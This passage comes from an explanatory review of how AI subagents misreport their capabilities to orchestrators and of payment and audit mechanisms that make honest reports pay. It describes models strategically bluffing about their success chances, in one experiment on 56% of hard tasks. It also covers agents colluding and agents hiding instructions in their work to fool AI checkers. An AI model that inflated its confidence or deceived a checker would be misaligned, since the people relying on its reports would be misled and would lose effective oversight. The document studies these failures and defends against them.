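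Mittal's argument is theoretical and includes no new measurements. It is strongest where callers can't learn from results. An orchestrator that keeps a track record will eventually notice an agent that is right only 60% of the time, provided something checks the answers. Exaggerated descriptions should therefore help an agent most when it is new or its work goes unchecked. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) list "capability-signaling gaming" and "capability misrouting" among 13 risks for companies whose agents work together.

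### Overconfidence without a motive

Agents also overstate their abilities when they have nothing to gain. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then had a fresh copy of each model review the finished work and estimate the chance it was correct. The copies gained nothing from a high estimate, but GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, against a success rate of 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% against 27%.

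An orchestrator needs estimates before the work starts, and these were also unreliable. Gemini's averaged 99%, so they could vary little between hard and easy tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a task that succeeded had received a higher estimate than a task that failed, for which guessing would give 50%. Before the work began, GPT-5.2-Codex reached 62%, Claude 64% and Gemini 53%, but these figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks.

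*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gives the clearest sign that overconfidence is often sincere, because in its experiment overconfidence cost the models money. Each model was offered nine coding jobs in series. For each job it accepted, it gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Every model still overestimated its chances after seeing its own failures. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more jobs, and their profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the estimates were the main problem.

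Overconfident estimates can still be useful for ranking problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures at 61.7% on average, but solved nine (10.3%). It solved three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%. An orchestrator that knew how much the model overestimates its chances could correct for it.

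Comparing different agents is harder, because they overestimate themselves by different amounts. On one set of command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Suppose that on some kind of task GLM-5.2 would succeed 60% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 40%. With the same errors, they would report 73% and 78%, and an orchestrator that believed them would choose the worse agent, even if neither was misreporting strategically.

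A track record can help correct such reports. Wang and Shu's system gives 60% of the weight to an agent's stated confidence and the rest to its record, and the combined figure differed from actual accuracy by an average of 8.7 percentage points. However, their agents gained nothing from being chosen, and one that did could exploit the system. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time but starts with a record of 0.5. If it reports its success rate honestly, it hands over its first task, but if it always states 100%, it has to fail 11 times in a row before the system takes a task away from it.

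To distinguish strategic misreporting from sincere error, researchers can compare what an agent reports with what it reports when nothing depends on the answer. They can also tell the agent its true chance of success, so that any false report must be deliberate or a slip. The next experiment did both.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The user could equally be an orchestrator. For each task, she either does the work herself, which costs her effort $e$ and always succeeds, or delegates it for a smaller fee $c$. A completed task is worth $r$ to her. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, she expects $rp-c$ from delegating and $r-e$ from doing the work, so she should delegate when

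$$p>1-\frac{e-c}{r}.$$

For example, let $r=10$, $e=6$ and $c=2$. The user nets 4 by doing the task herself and $10p-2$ on average by delegating, so she should delegate if $p$ is above 0.6.

The agent knows its chance of success but the user doesn't. In the experiments, that chance is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. The agent reports "high" or "low", and the user decides whether to delegate. She pays the fee even if the agent fails, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates. An orchestrator likewise sees a subagent's results only on the tasks it delegates.

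Agents are either honest, always reporting the truth, or strategic, reporting whatever earns them the most in fees over two rounds. They also differ in ability, meaning how often a task is easy for them. The user starts with beliefs about how likely the agent is to be honest and how likely it is to be able, and updates both after the first round.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Arghal and colleagues find that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium. In the second round, the agent no longer has a reputation to protect, so if the user delegates after a high report, a strategic agent with a hard task will report "high" and take the fee.

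An agent's reputation does not always keep it honest in the first round. Suppose the user believes that all agents report honestly in this round. She then takes a high report to mean that the task is easy, and because agents fail 15% of easy tasks, she puts a failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent can therefore give a high report on a hard task and gain the fee without harming its reputation, so the user's belief can't be correct.

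The user may go on delegating even if she knows that some agents overstate their competence. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half the agents are strategic. The strategic agents always report "high", while the others report honestly. Out of 100 tasks, the user gets high reports on all 50 easy ones and 25 of the hard ones. Agents would succeed on about 46 of these 75, or 62%, which is just above her threshold of 60%. If every agent were strategic, all 100 tasks would get high reports but agents would succeed on only half, so she should stop delegating.

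How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would cost it. Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on this round's fee and $1-\delta$ the weight on the next. If a single failure would lose it the next fee, a bluff on a hard task gains $\delta c$ for certain and loses $(1-\delta)c$ with a probability of 0.85. Bluffing on every hard task pays if

$$\delta>0.85\,(1-\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta>0.46.$$

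A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and bluffing would no longer hurt the agent's reputation. If the user trusts agents so much that their reputations would survive a failure, strategic agents bluff on every hard task, however patient they are.

### When under-reporting pays

A strategic agent could also report "low" on an easy task. This costs it work unless the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Let $h$ be the share of honest agents, and let strategic agents report "high" on a share $\sigma^+$ of easy tasks and $\sigma^-$ of hard ones. The user then gets a high report on $h+(1-h)\sigma^+$ of easy tasks and $(1-h)\sigma^-$ of hard ones. For a low report to be the better sign, or an equally good one, the second share must be at least as large as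 the first:

$$\sigma^--\sigma^+\ge\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

The left side can't exceed 1, so at most half of the agents can be honest. If 60% are honest, for example, the user gets high reports on at least 60% of easy tasks and at most 40% of hard ones, whatever the strategic agents do. If only 30% are honest, strategic agents could report "low" on every easy task and "high" on 60% of hard ones. The user would then get high reports on 30% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones, so a high report would be evidence that the task is hard.

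Under-reporting in this game therefore always comes with over-reporting, and it requires a user who expects most agents to be strategic. An orchestrator seems unlikely to be run on that expectation. But a different reward could make under-reporting more common. If developers judged a subagent by its success rate instead of its number of tasks, a subagent with a 90% success rate could protect it by understating its chances on a task it would complete 70% of the time. The orchestrator might then send the task to a subagent less likely to complete it.

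### A model that knew it would probably fail

Arghal and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so it could not overestimate by mistake. They collected about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of the user's stated beliefs and the weight on the first round.

The model reported "high" on 56.0% of the hard tasks, where it had information that its chance of success was 15%. It also reported "high" on 98.3% of the easy tasks. Because it so rarely under-reported on these, the experiment can't show whether models under-report in the conditions the theory describes, as Arghal and colleagues acknowledge.

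The theory predicts that a strategic agent would bluff by reporting "high" on every hard task, but the model did so on only 71.6%. It seems to have underestimated the user's trust. The payoffs it wrote down imply about a 68% chance that she would accept a high report, in cases where she always would have.

To work out the cost to the user, Arghal and colleagues compared her payoff with what she would get from an honest agent. If she believes every report, the model's bluffing destroys 68% of the gains from delegation. The example with $r=10$ shows how the loss can be so large. An honest agent raises her average payoff from 4 to 5.25 when half the tasks are easy, a gain of 1.25. Each bluff she believes leaves her with an average of −0.5 instead of 4. If the agent bluffs on 56% of hard tasks, she loses

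$$0.5\times0.56\times4.5=1.26$$

per task, which is the whole gain. The published figure is lower because half of the agents in that calculation are honest on average. It also assumes, without testing it, that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round.

Even if the user knows exactly how often agents bluff, about 71% of the loss remains, because she can't tell which reports of high competence are bluffs.

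The researchers also gave the same model 478 real mathematics questions without telling it its chance of success. When they asked only for an answer and a confidence level, its stated confidence averaged 82.2% and it was right 72.6% of the time. Inside the game, its stated confidence averaged 85.8% and it was right 66.5% of the time. Its overconfidence doubled, but mostly because its answers got worse, which Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain. The incentive had a clearer effect on how well the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points outside the game to 13.9 points inside it.

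### Why a scoring rule fails at a cutoff

Developers might score agents' reports to encourage honesty. A common choice is the Brier score, $1-(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is now the reported probability and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent believes its chance of success is $q$ but reports $q+d$, its average score falls by $d^2$. An agent that optimizes only for its score therefore does best by reporting $q$.

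This changes when the report also decides who gets the work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, consider an orchestrator that selects the few agents with the highest reports. Let $b$ be the benefit of being selected and $\eta$ the weight on the score. If an agent just misses the cutoff, raising its report by $d$ to get over it pays whenever

$$b>\eta d^2.$$

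Suppose the table reader estimates its chance of success at 60% and the cutoff is 65%. It reports 70%, so $d=0.1$. With $\eta=1$, this lowers its score by 0.01. If being selected adds 0.05, its net gain is 0.04.

A larger weight deters some exaggerations but not all. To make this one unprofitable, $\eta$ would have to be at least 5. If the table reader were so close to the cutoff that exaggerating by 0.01 was enough to get it selected, $\eta$ would have to be at least 500. However large the weight, some agent could be close enough to the cutoff to gain, because selection brings the whole benefit at once while the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is almost zero.

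Hiding the cutoff doesn't remove the incentive either. Suppose the table reader knows only that the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere up to 0.5 above its true belief. Exaggerating by $d$ then gives it a chance of $2d$ of being selected, so its expected gain is

$$0.05\times2d-d^2=0.1d-d^2,$$

which is highest at $d=0.05$. It would exaggerate by five points instead of ten.

One agent's exaggeration can also push others to exaggerate. If the table reader takes the last available place from an honest agent that reported 65%, the honest agent can win it back by reporting 71%. An orchestrator that keeps choosing the highest reports may reward agents for outbidding one another.

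### Reporting without a calculator

Zhou and colleagues used 200 web-search queries to test whether language models exaggerate in this way without help with the arithmetic. For each query, six agents built on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already found candidate documents and stated their confidence. The orchestrator would select two of the six agents. The researchers kept the documents and evidence fixed and asked each agent for a final confidence under different payoffs.

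| Payoff stated to the agents | Change in confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (a neutral second request) | 0 | 0.0% |
| A benefit for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Changes are measured against the neutral request because simply asking again moved reports up or down by 0.185 on average. Eligible agents are those whose first report was below the cutoff. The neutral request moved none of them over it, so the stated benefit caused the crossings.

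The result with the Brier score is harder to interpret. According to the appendix, being selected was worth 1 in these experiments and the score had a weight of 1. By the researchers' formula, any exaggeration that won selection therefore benefited the agent, and a larger weight would probably have deterred more agents. Surprisingly, about half of them stayed below the cutoff. They may not have worked out that crossing it would benefit them. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the share that crossed under the same kind of score rose to 75.3%.

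A well-calibrated agent can still gain by exaggerating. In a separate simulation, software chose the report that gave each agent the highest reward under the Brier score. DeepSeek's first reports were much more accurate than the Qwen models', yet the software changed them the most, by an average of 0.668 compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. An agent that correctly believes its document is poor starts further below the cutoff, so it has to exaggerate more to clear it.

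### What an incentive in a prompt can show

In both experiments, the researchers stated the incentive in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues also told the model that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", that its signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximize its payoff. A model that bluffs under these instructions is partly following them. The 56% therefore shows that the model could work out that exaggerating would raise its payoff, and would then exaggerate, but it doesn't estimate how often subagents bluff in real systems.

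The rate also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Arghal and colleagues tried several versions on the same 100 combinations, and the share of hard tasks reported as "high" ranged from 56.0% to 85.9%. The main result comes from the version with the least bluffing, which asked the model to write down its expected payoffs before reporting.

Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that the incentive caused the change, because they compared the same agents on the same documents with and without it. But they, too, stated the payoffs openly, and most of their agents were small models.

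These experiments are most relevant to vendors. A vendor could prompt its agent to win as much work as possible, and the orchestrator would never see the instruction. The results suggest that this prompt would be enough to distort the agent's reports, without any training. The risk is lower when one developer controls all the subagents, since it has no reason to give them such an instruction.

Neither experiment tested whether subagents would learn to exaggerate from training. It is plausible that they would, since Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on human feedback became manipulative without being asked to. A direct test would train two copies of a subagent, rewarding one for being chosen and the other for the team's success. Researchers would measure each copy's success rate on a set of tasks, then ask both for confidence reports on those tasks, with no incentive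 in the prompt.

That last measurement is essential, because a subagent that learned to exaggerate in training might give the same inflated figure in response to a neutral request as when it could gain or lose work. The comparison that Zhou and colleagues used would then show no difference, and the exaggeration would look like ordinary overconfidence even though the reward had caused it.

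## Audits and payments that make honest reports pay

An agent that gains from being chosen has a reason to exaggerate its chance of success. Scoring its accuracy doesn't remove that reason when its chance is near the cutoff for being chosen, but a payment that also accounts for what being chosen is worth to the agent can. However, such payments require someone to check results, and a developer who can do that may not need to ask the agents for estimates.

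### Scoring a stated probability

A scoring rule pays an agent according to its reported probability $r$ and the result $y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rule is proper if the agent maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief $q$. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules aren't proper. Suppose the table reader estimates its chance of success at 60% and the score is $1-|r-y|$. Its expected score is 0.52 if it reports 60% and 0.60 if it reports 100%, so it does best by reporting certainty.

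The Brier score avoids this. It is strictly proper, meaning that an agent's average score falls whenever its report differs from its belief. The table reader's expected score is now 0.76 if it reports 60% and 0.60 if it reports 100%.

### Cancelling the benefit of being chosen

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied forecasters who have a stake in the decision their forecasts inform. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier deducts from the forecaster's payment whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. He proved that a payment rule makes honest reporting optimal in this setting only if it equals a proper score minus that gain.

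Zhou and colleagues call this Compensated Proper Scoring and apply it to agents. With full checking, the payment is

$$T=-G+\eta S(r,y),$$

where $G$ is the agent's benefit from the orchestrator's choice, $S$ is the Brier score and $\eta$ is its weight. The agent receives $G$ by being chosen and loses it again in the payment, so only the score is left. In the earlier example, the table reader raised its report from 60% to 70% to clear a cutoff, gaining 0.05 from being chosen and losing 0.01 in score. With the 0.05 deducted, it only loses.

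The deduction can make agents unwilling to take part. Suppose being chosen is worth 1, and the orchestrator chooses an agent with a 60% chance of success. The agent expects a score of 0.76 and pays 1, so it is 0.24 worse off than if the orchestrator had chosen it without any payments. A developer can require its own subagents to report anyway, but an outside vendor might refuse unless the developer paid more.

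### Charging an agent for the place it takes

Zhou and colleagues' own proposal, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, also rewards success and charges agents for displacing others. The payment to agent $i$ is

$$T_i=-G_i+\frac{z_i}{\epsilon_i}\big[x_iy_i+\eta S(r_i,y_i)\big]-p_i.$$

The first term is the same compensation as before. The fraction accounts for random audits, where $z_i$ is 1 if the orchestrator checks the agent's answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $\epsilon_i$ is the probability of a check. As in the doubly robust estimator, dividing by this probability weights the checked results to represent the unchecked ones too, so the average payment is the same as with full checking.

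Inside the brackets, $x_i$ is the value of the place the agent gets, or zero if it gets none, so $x_iy_i$ rewards success in that place. The score $S$ is meant to make the agent report its exact belief.

The last term, $p_i$, is the charge for displacing others. The orchestrator works out the highest total value the other agents could have had without agent $i$, going by their reports, and subtracts the total they have with it. Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and a rival reports 0.6. An agent that takes the place costs the rival 0.6, so it pays 0.6. If its true chance is 0.5 but it reports 0.7, it wins the place and, apart from the score, expects

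$$0.5-0.6=-0.1.$$

Had the agent honestly reported 0.5, it would have lost the place and paid nothing. An agent with a true chance of 0.8 would win with an honest report and have an expected payoff of 0.2. As in a second-price auction, the report determines whether the agent wins but not how much it pays.

The charge alone doesn't reward the agent for reporting its exact chance, since an agent with a chance of 0.8 would pay 0.6 whether it reported 0.7 or 0.99. Adding the score makes 0.8 its single best report. Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the other agents report, if the mechanism's assumptions are met.

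Compensated scoring already gives the same guarantee, but the charge increases the loss from small exaggerations near the cutoff. Suppose an agent with a true chance of 0.59 reports 0.61 to beat the rival's 0.60. Under compensated scoring with $\eta=1$, it loses 0.0004. The audited mechanism adds a loss of 0.01, so the total is 26 times as large. An agent that calculates its payoffs only roughly should therefore be less likely to take a place it shouldn't have.

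Zhou and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They added random errors to the payoffs, and software then chose each agent's report. The errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under the audited mechanism. Compensated scoring came close to the audited mechanism only when its score had about eight times the weight.

### Agents with a payoff calculator

Zhou and colleagues also tested both payments on language models, using the same web-search queries and agents as before. The agents had the tool that lists the payoff of each possible report. The tool didn't mark the highest payoff, and each agent chose its own report.

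| Payment | Mean distortion | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | Selection matched the ideal | Chose a report with the highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score without compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Distortion is the gap between an agent's report and the confidence it held before the payments applied. The ideal selection is the one those original confidences would have produced.

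Both payments removed nearly all the distortion. But with the calculator, an agent only had to find the largest number in a list, and compensation had made the honest report's number the largest. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either payment on models without the calculator. Without it, agents might miss the benefit of honesty, just as about half of them missed the benefit of exaggerating under the Brier score.

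The audited mechanism's advantage in simulation only partly carried over. Slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff, but the selection matched the ideal 7 percentage points less often than under compensated scoring (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). Compensated scoring, the simpler payment, seems to have been the better choice for these models.

Honest reports can also be badly wrong, because payments for honesty can reveal agents' beliefs to the orchestrator but can't improve those beliefs. The agents' original confidences had an average squared error of 0.414, while an agent that always reported 50% would have had an error of 0.25. When agents discussed their estimates first, the error fell to 0.198, but a standard measure of the search results' ranking quality also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. Better probabilities on average therefore don't guarantee a better ranking of agents.

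### What the payments assume

Both payments depend on an accurate figure for what being chosen is worth. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 5% error in this figure, the share of selections that matched the ideal fell from 100% to 46.5% under the audited mechanism and to about 15% under compensated scoring. If being chosen is worth 1 and the orchestrator deducts 0.95, the remaining 0.05 makes exaggerations of up to 22 points profitable under compensated scoring, because $0.22^2\approx0.05$. With one place worth 1, the audited mechanism reduces this limit to about 5 points. Vendors may also benefit in ways the orchestrator can't see, such as publicity or data about users.

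The agents' answers must also be final before they report their confidence. In these experiments, each agent had already found its documents, so it couldn't change its work in response to the payment. The orchestrator could also audit agents it hadn't chosen. If an orchestrator asks for confidence before work starts, it can't audit the agents it turns down, because they never do the work.

If an orchestrator scores only the agent it chooses, agents have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and the cutoff for being chosen is 65%. An honest report earns nothing, while a report of 70% wins the work and an expected score of 0.75. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper score fails when only the chosen option has an outcome. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that no scoring rule guarantees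 honesty if the decision maker always picks the highest forecast.

Random assignment can help here, as it does in finding capability gaps. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem that a decision market, in which forecasts determine what the decision maker does, is strictly proper only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The paper also shows that, under certain conditions, agents' uncertainty about one another's reports can replace the random choice.

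Another solution is to drop the score and keep the rest of the audited mechanism, because the success reward and the displacement charge require only the winners' results. Zhou and colleagues simulated this version on 50 database faults, with six agents competing for two places. By the benchmark's measure, the two chosen agents succeeded in 88.0% of cases, compared with 90.7% under the full mechanism and 62.7% under the Brier score alone. Without the score, however, agents' exact probabilities become unreliable.

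Auditing fewer answers saves money but makes payments erratic. At a 10% audit rate, each checked result is given ten times the weight, and in about half of all rounds the orchestrator checks none of the six agents. Compared with full auditing, the variance of payments was 15 times as high on the search queries and 30 times as high on the database faults. The theory assumes that agents care only about their average payment, which may not be true of a small vendor.

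It also assumes that they care only about the current round. The agent that reported 0.7 with a true chance of 0.5 loses 0.14 in total, but it might accept that loss to get established with a new customer. Agents can also collude. Suppose one vendor owns two agents with chances of 0.6 and 0.5. If the weaker one reports 0, it loses 0.25 in score, but the stronger one's charge falls from 0.5 to 0.

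Finally, payments work only if the agent responds to them. A frozen subagent has no use for money and learns nothing from receiving it. A payment can affect its behavior only if its prompt describes the payment, or if a vendor or developer changes the agent to earn more. Zhou and colleagues tested only descriptions in prompts.

### Testing agents instead of asking them

An orchestrator could ignore self-reports and rely on independent tests, so paying for honest reports makes sense only if they add information that the tests don't provide, such as how hard the current task looks to the agent. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) checked whether they do in *MarketBench* by asking six models to estimate their chances of success on 93 software tasks before attempting them. The models' success rates were all between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%.

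Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates more accurate than using the model's overall success rate for every task, with squared errors 6% and 2% lower. For the other four, an orchestrator that relied on the reports would have done worse than one that ignored them. When the researchers showed each model its own past results, the estimates improved but were still, on the whole, slightly worse than the overall success rates.

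These errors can ruin an auction that rewards honest bids. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated one in which a model won a task if its bid was below a random price between $0 and $1. It received that price for a success and paid a $2 penalty for a failure. Ignoring running costs, the lowest bid at which a model with success probability $p$ breaks even is

$$\frac{2(1-p)}{p}.$$

GPT-5.2 estimated its chance of success at 63% on average, which gives a bid of about $1.16, more than the highest price on offer. It won only 5.4% of its auctions. Its actual success rate was 80.6%, so it should have bid about $0.48. Gemini 3 Pro's overconfident estimates led to bids of about $0.15, and it won 84.6% of its auctions. Both models bid what their estimates implied, so there was no misreporting for the payment rule to correct.

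In a live test on 50 tasks, agents that bid for work solved 23, while a central router using the same agents solved 27. An earlier run of the same bidding market had solved 29, so we can't tell from this test which method is better.

Independent tests also avoid exaggeration. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) proposes labelling every quality score as self-reported, observed in use, certified by a third party or measured on an outside benchmark. In a simulation of ten agents, three of which exaggerated heavily, choosing by self-reported quality gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 from choosing at random and 0.95 from choosing by certified quality. But the certified scores were the agents' true quality, so the 0.95 depends on perfect information, which no real test provides. Choosing by self-reports did worse than choosing at random in only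 10 of 36 variations of the simulation.

Prakash also tried three versions of Claude on ten tasks, with the weakest claiming to be the best. Choosing by self-report led to an average grade of 8.9 out of 10, while choosing by certified quality and choosing at random both led to 9.3. The test is too small to show much, and it gives no evidence that certification beats random choice.

Track records are an easier source of independent evidence. In Qiao's system, results soon override an agent's stated confidence, so the agent gains little by inflating it. But a dishonest vendor could return under a new name and benefit from inflated confidence again. Qiao also assumes that agents don't act strategically.

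### Paying only for work that passes a check

Orchestrators can also make payment depend on the finished work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends delegating a task only if someone can verify the result. If nobody can, the orchestrator should divide the task until each part can be verified. Agents would bid for these parts, and a contract would hold the payment in escrow until the work passes verification.

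An agent would also post a bond, which it could lose if the orchestrator successfully disputed its work. The sample bid in the proposal quotes $5 and offers a bond of $0.50. Suppose the agent collects $5 if its work passes, loses the bond if it doesn't, and spends $1 on the attempt either way. It profits on average if

$$5p-0.5(1-p)>1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.27.$$

Without the bond the threshold would be 0.20, so such a small bond deters few weak agents. To deter every agent with less than a 60% chance, the bond would have to be $5, as large as the payment.

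Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts, bonds and dispute panels but report no experiments testing them. In other 2026 papers on similar ideas, Fradkin and Krishnan tested bidding, and Prakash built software for contracts that set a budget and a deadline. Prakash's software checks a contract in less than a millionth of a second, but it doesn't judge whether the answer is right, and an agent can misreport how much of its budget it used. *Diagon* (2026) provides a test market with sealed bids and reputation histories, which researchers could use to study such rules in combination.

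### What checking costs and how it can fail

Asking for bids already takes extra computation. *Agora* (2026), an auction that weighs agents' confidence against their price and speed, makes one extra query for every part of a task and every eligible agent. A task with ten parts and seven agents eligible for each part needs 70 extra queries before any work begins. Fradkin and Krishnan's market used 33% more tokens in total than GPT-5.2 working alone, partly because several agents read each task before bidding.

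Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a wrong spending figure costs the user $20, and a $1 check catches 80% of errors. If the table reader is wrong 10% of the time, the check prevents an average loss of $1.60. If it is wrong 5% of the time, that falls to $0.80, and checking every table costs more than it saves. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest monitoring trusted agents less, and handling small, routine tasks without any of these mechanisms.

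They also list stronger forms of verification, but each has limits. A cryptographic proof can show that an agent ran a particular program correctly, but a table reader that runs correctly can still misread a header. Several agents can check an answer independently and earn a reward for agreeing with the majority, but copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

A subagent might also learn to fool the checker. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could hide instructions in their work to manipulate an AI checker, but they don't measure how often this would succeed. AI judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them, as Garg and Sagtani's did.

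Audited payments can't correct for a checker that agents have learned to fool, because the checker decides what counts as a success. If the agent with a true chance of 0.5 gets 40% of its wrong answers past the audit, it passes 70% of the time. Its most profitable report is then 0.7, and against the rival that reports 0.6, it expects to gain 0.1 after the displacement charge instead of losing 0.1. The mechanism would still reward accurate estimates, as designed, but they would be estimates of the chance of passing the audit. Developers could find the problem by having a person recheck some of the answers that passed. In this example, about 14 out of every 50 would be wrong.
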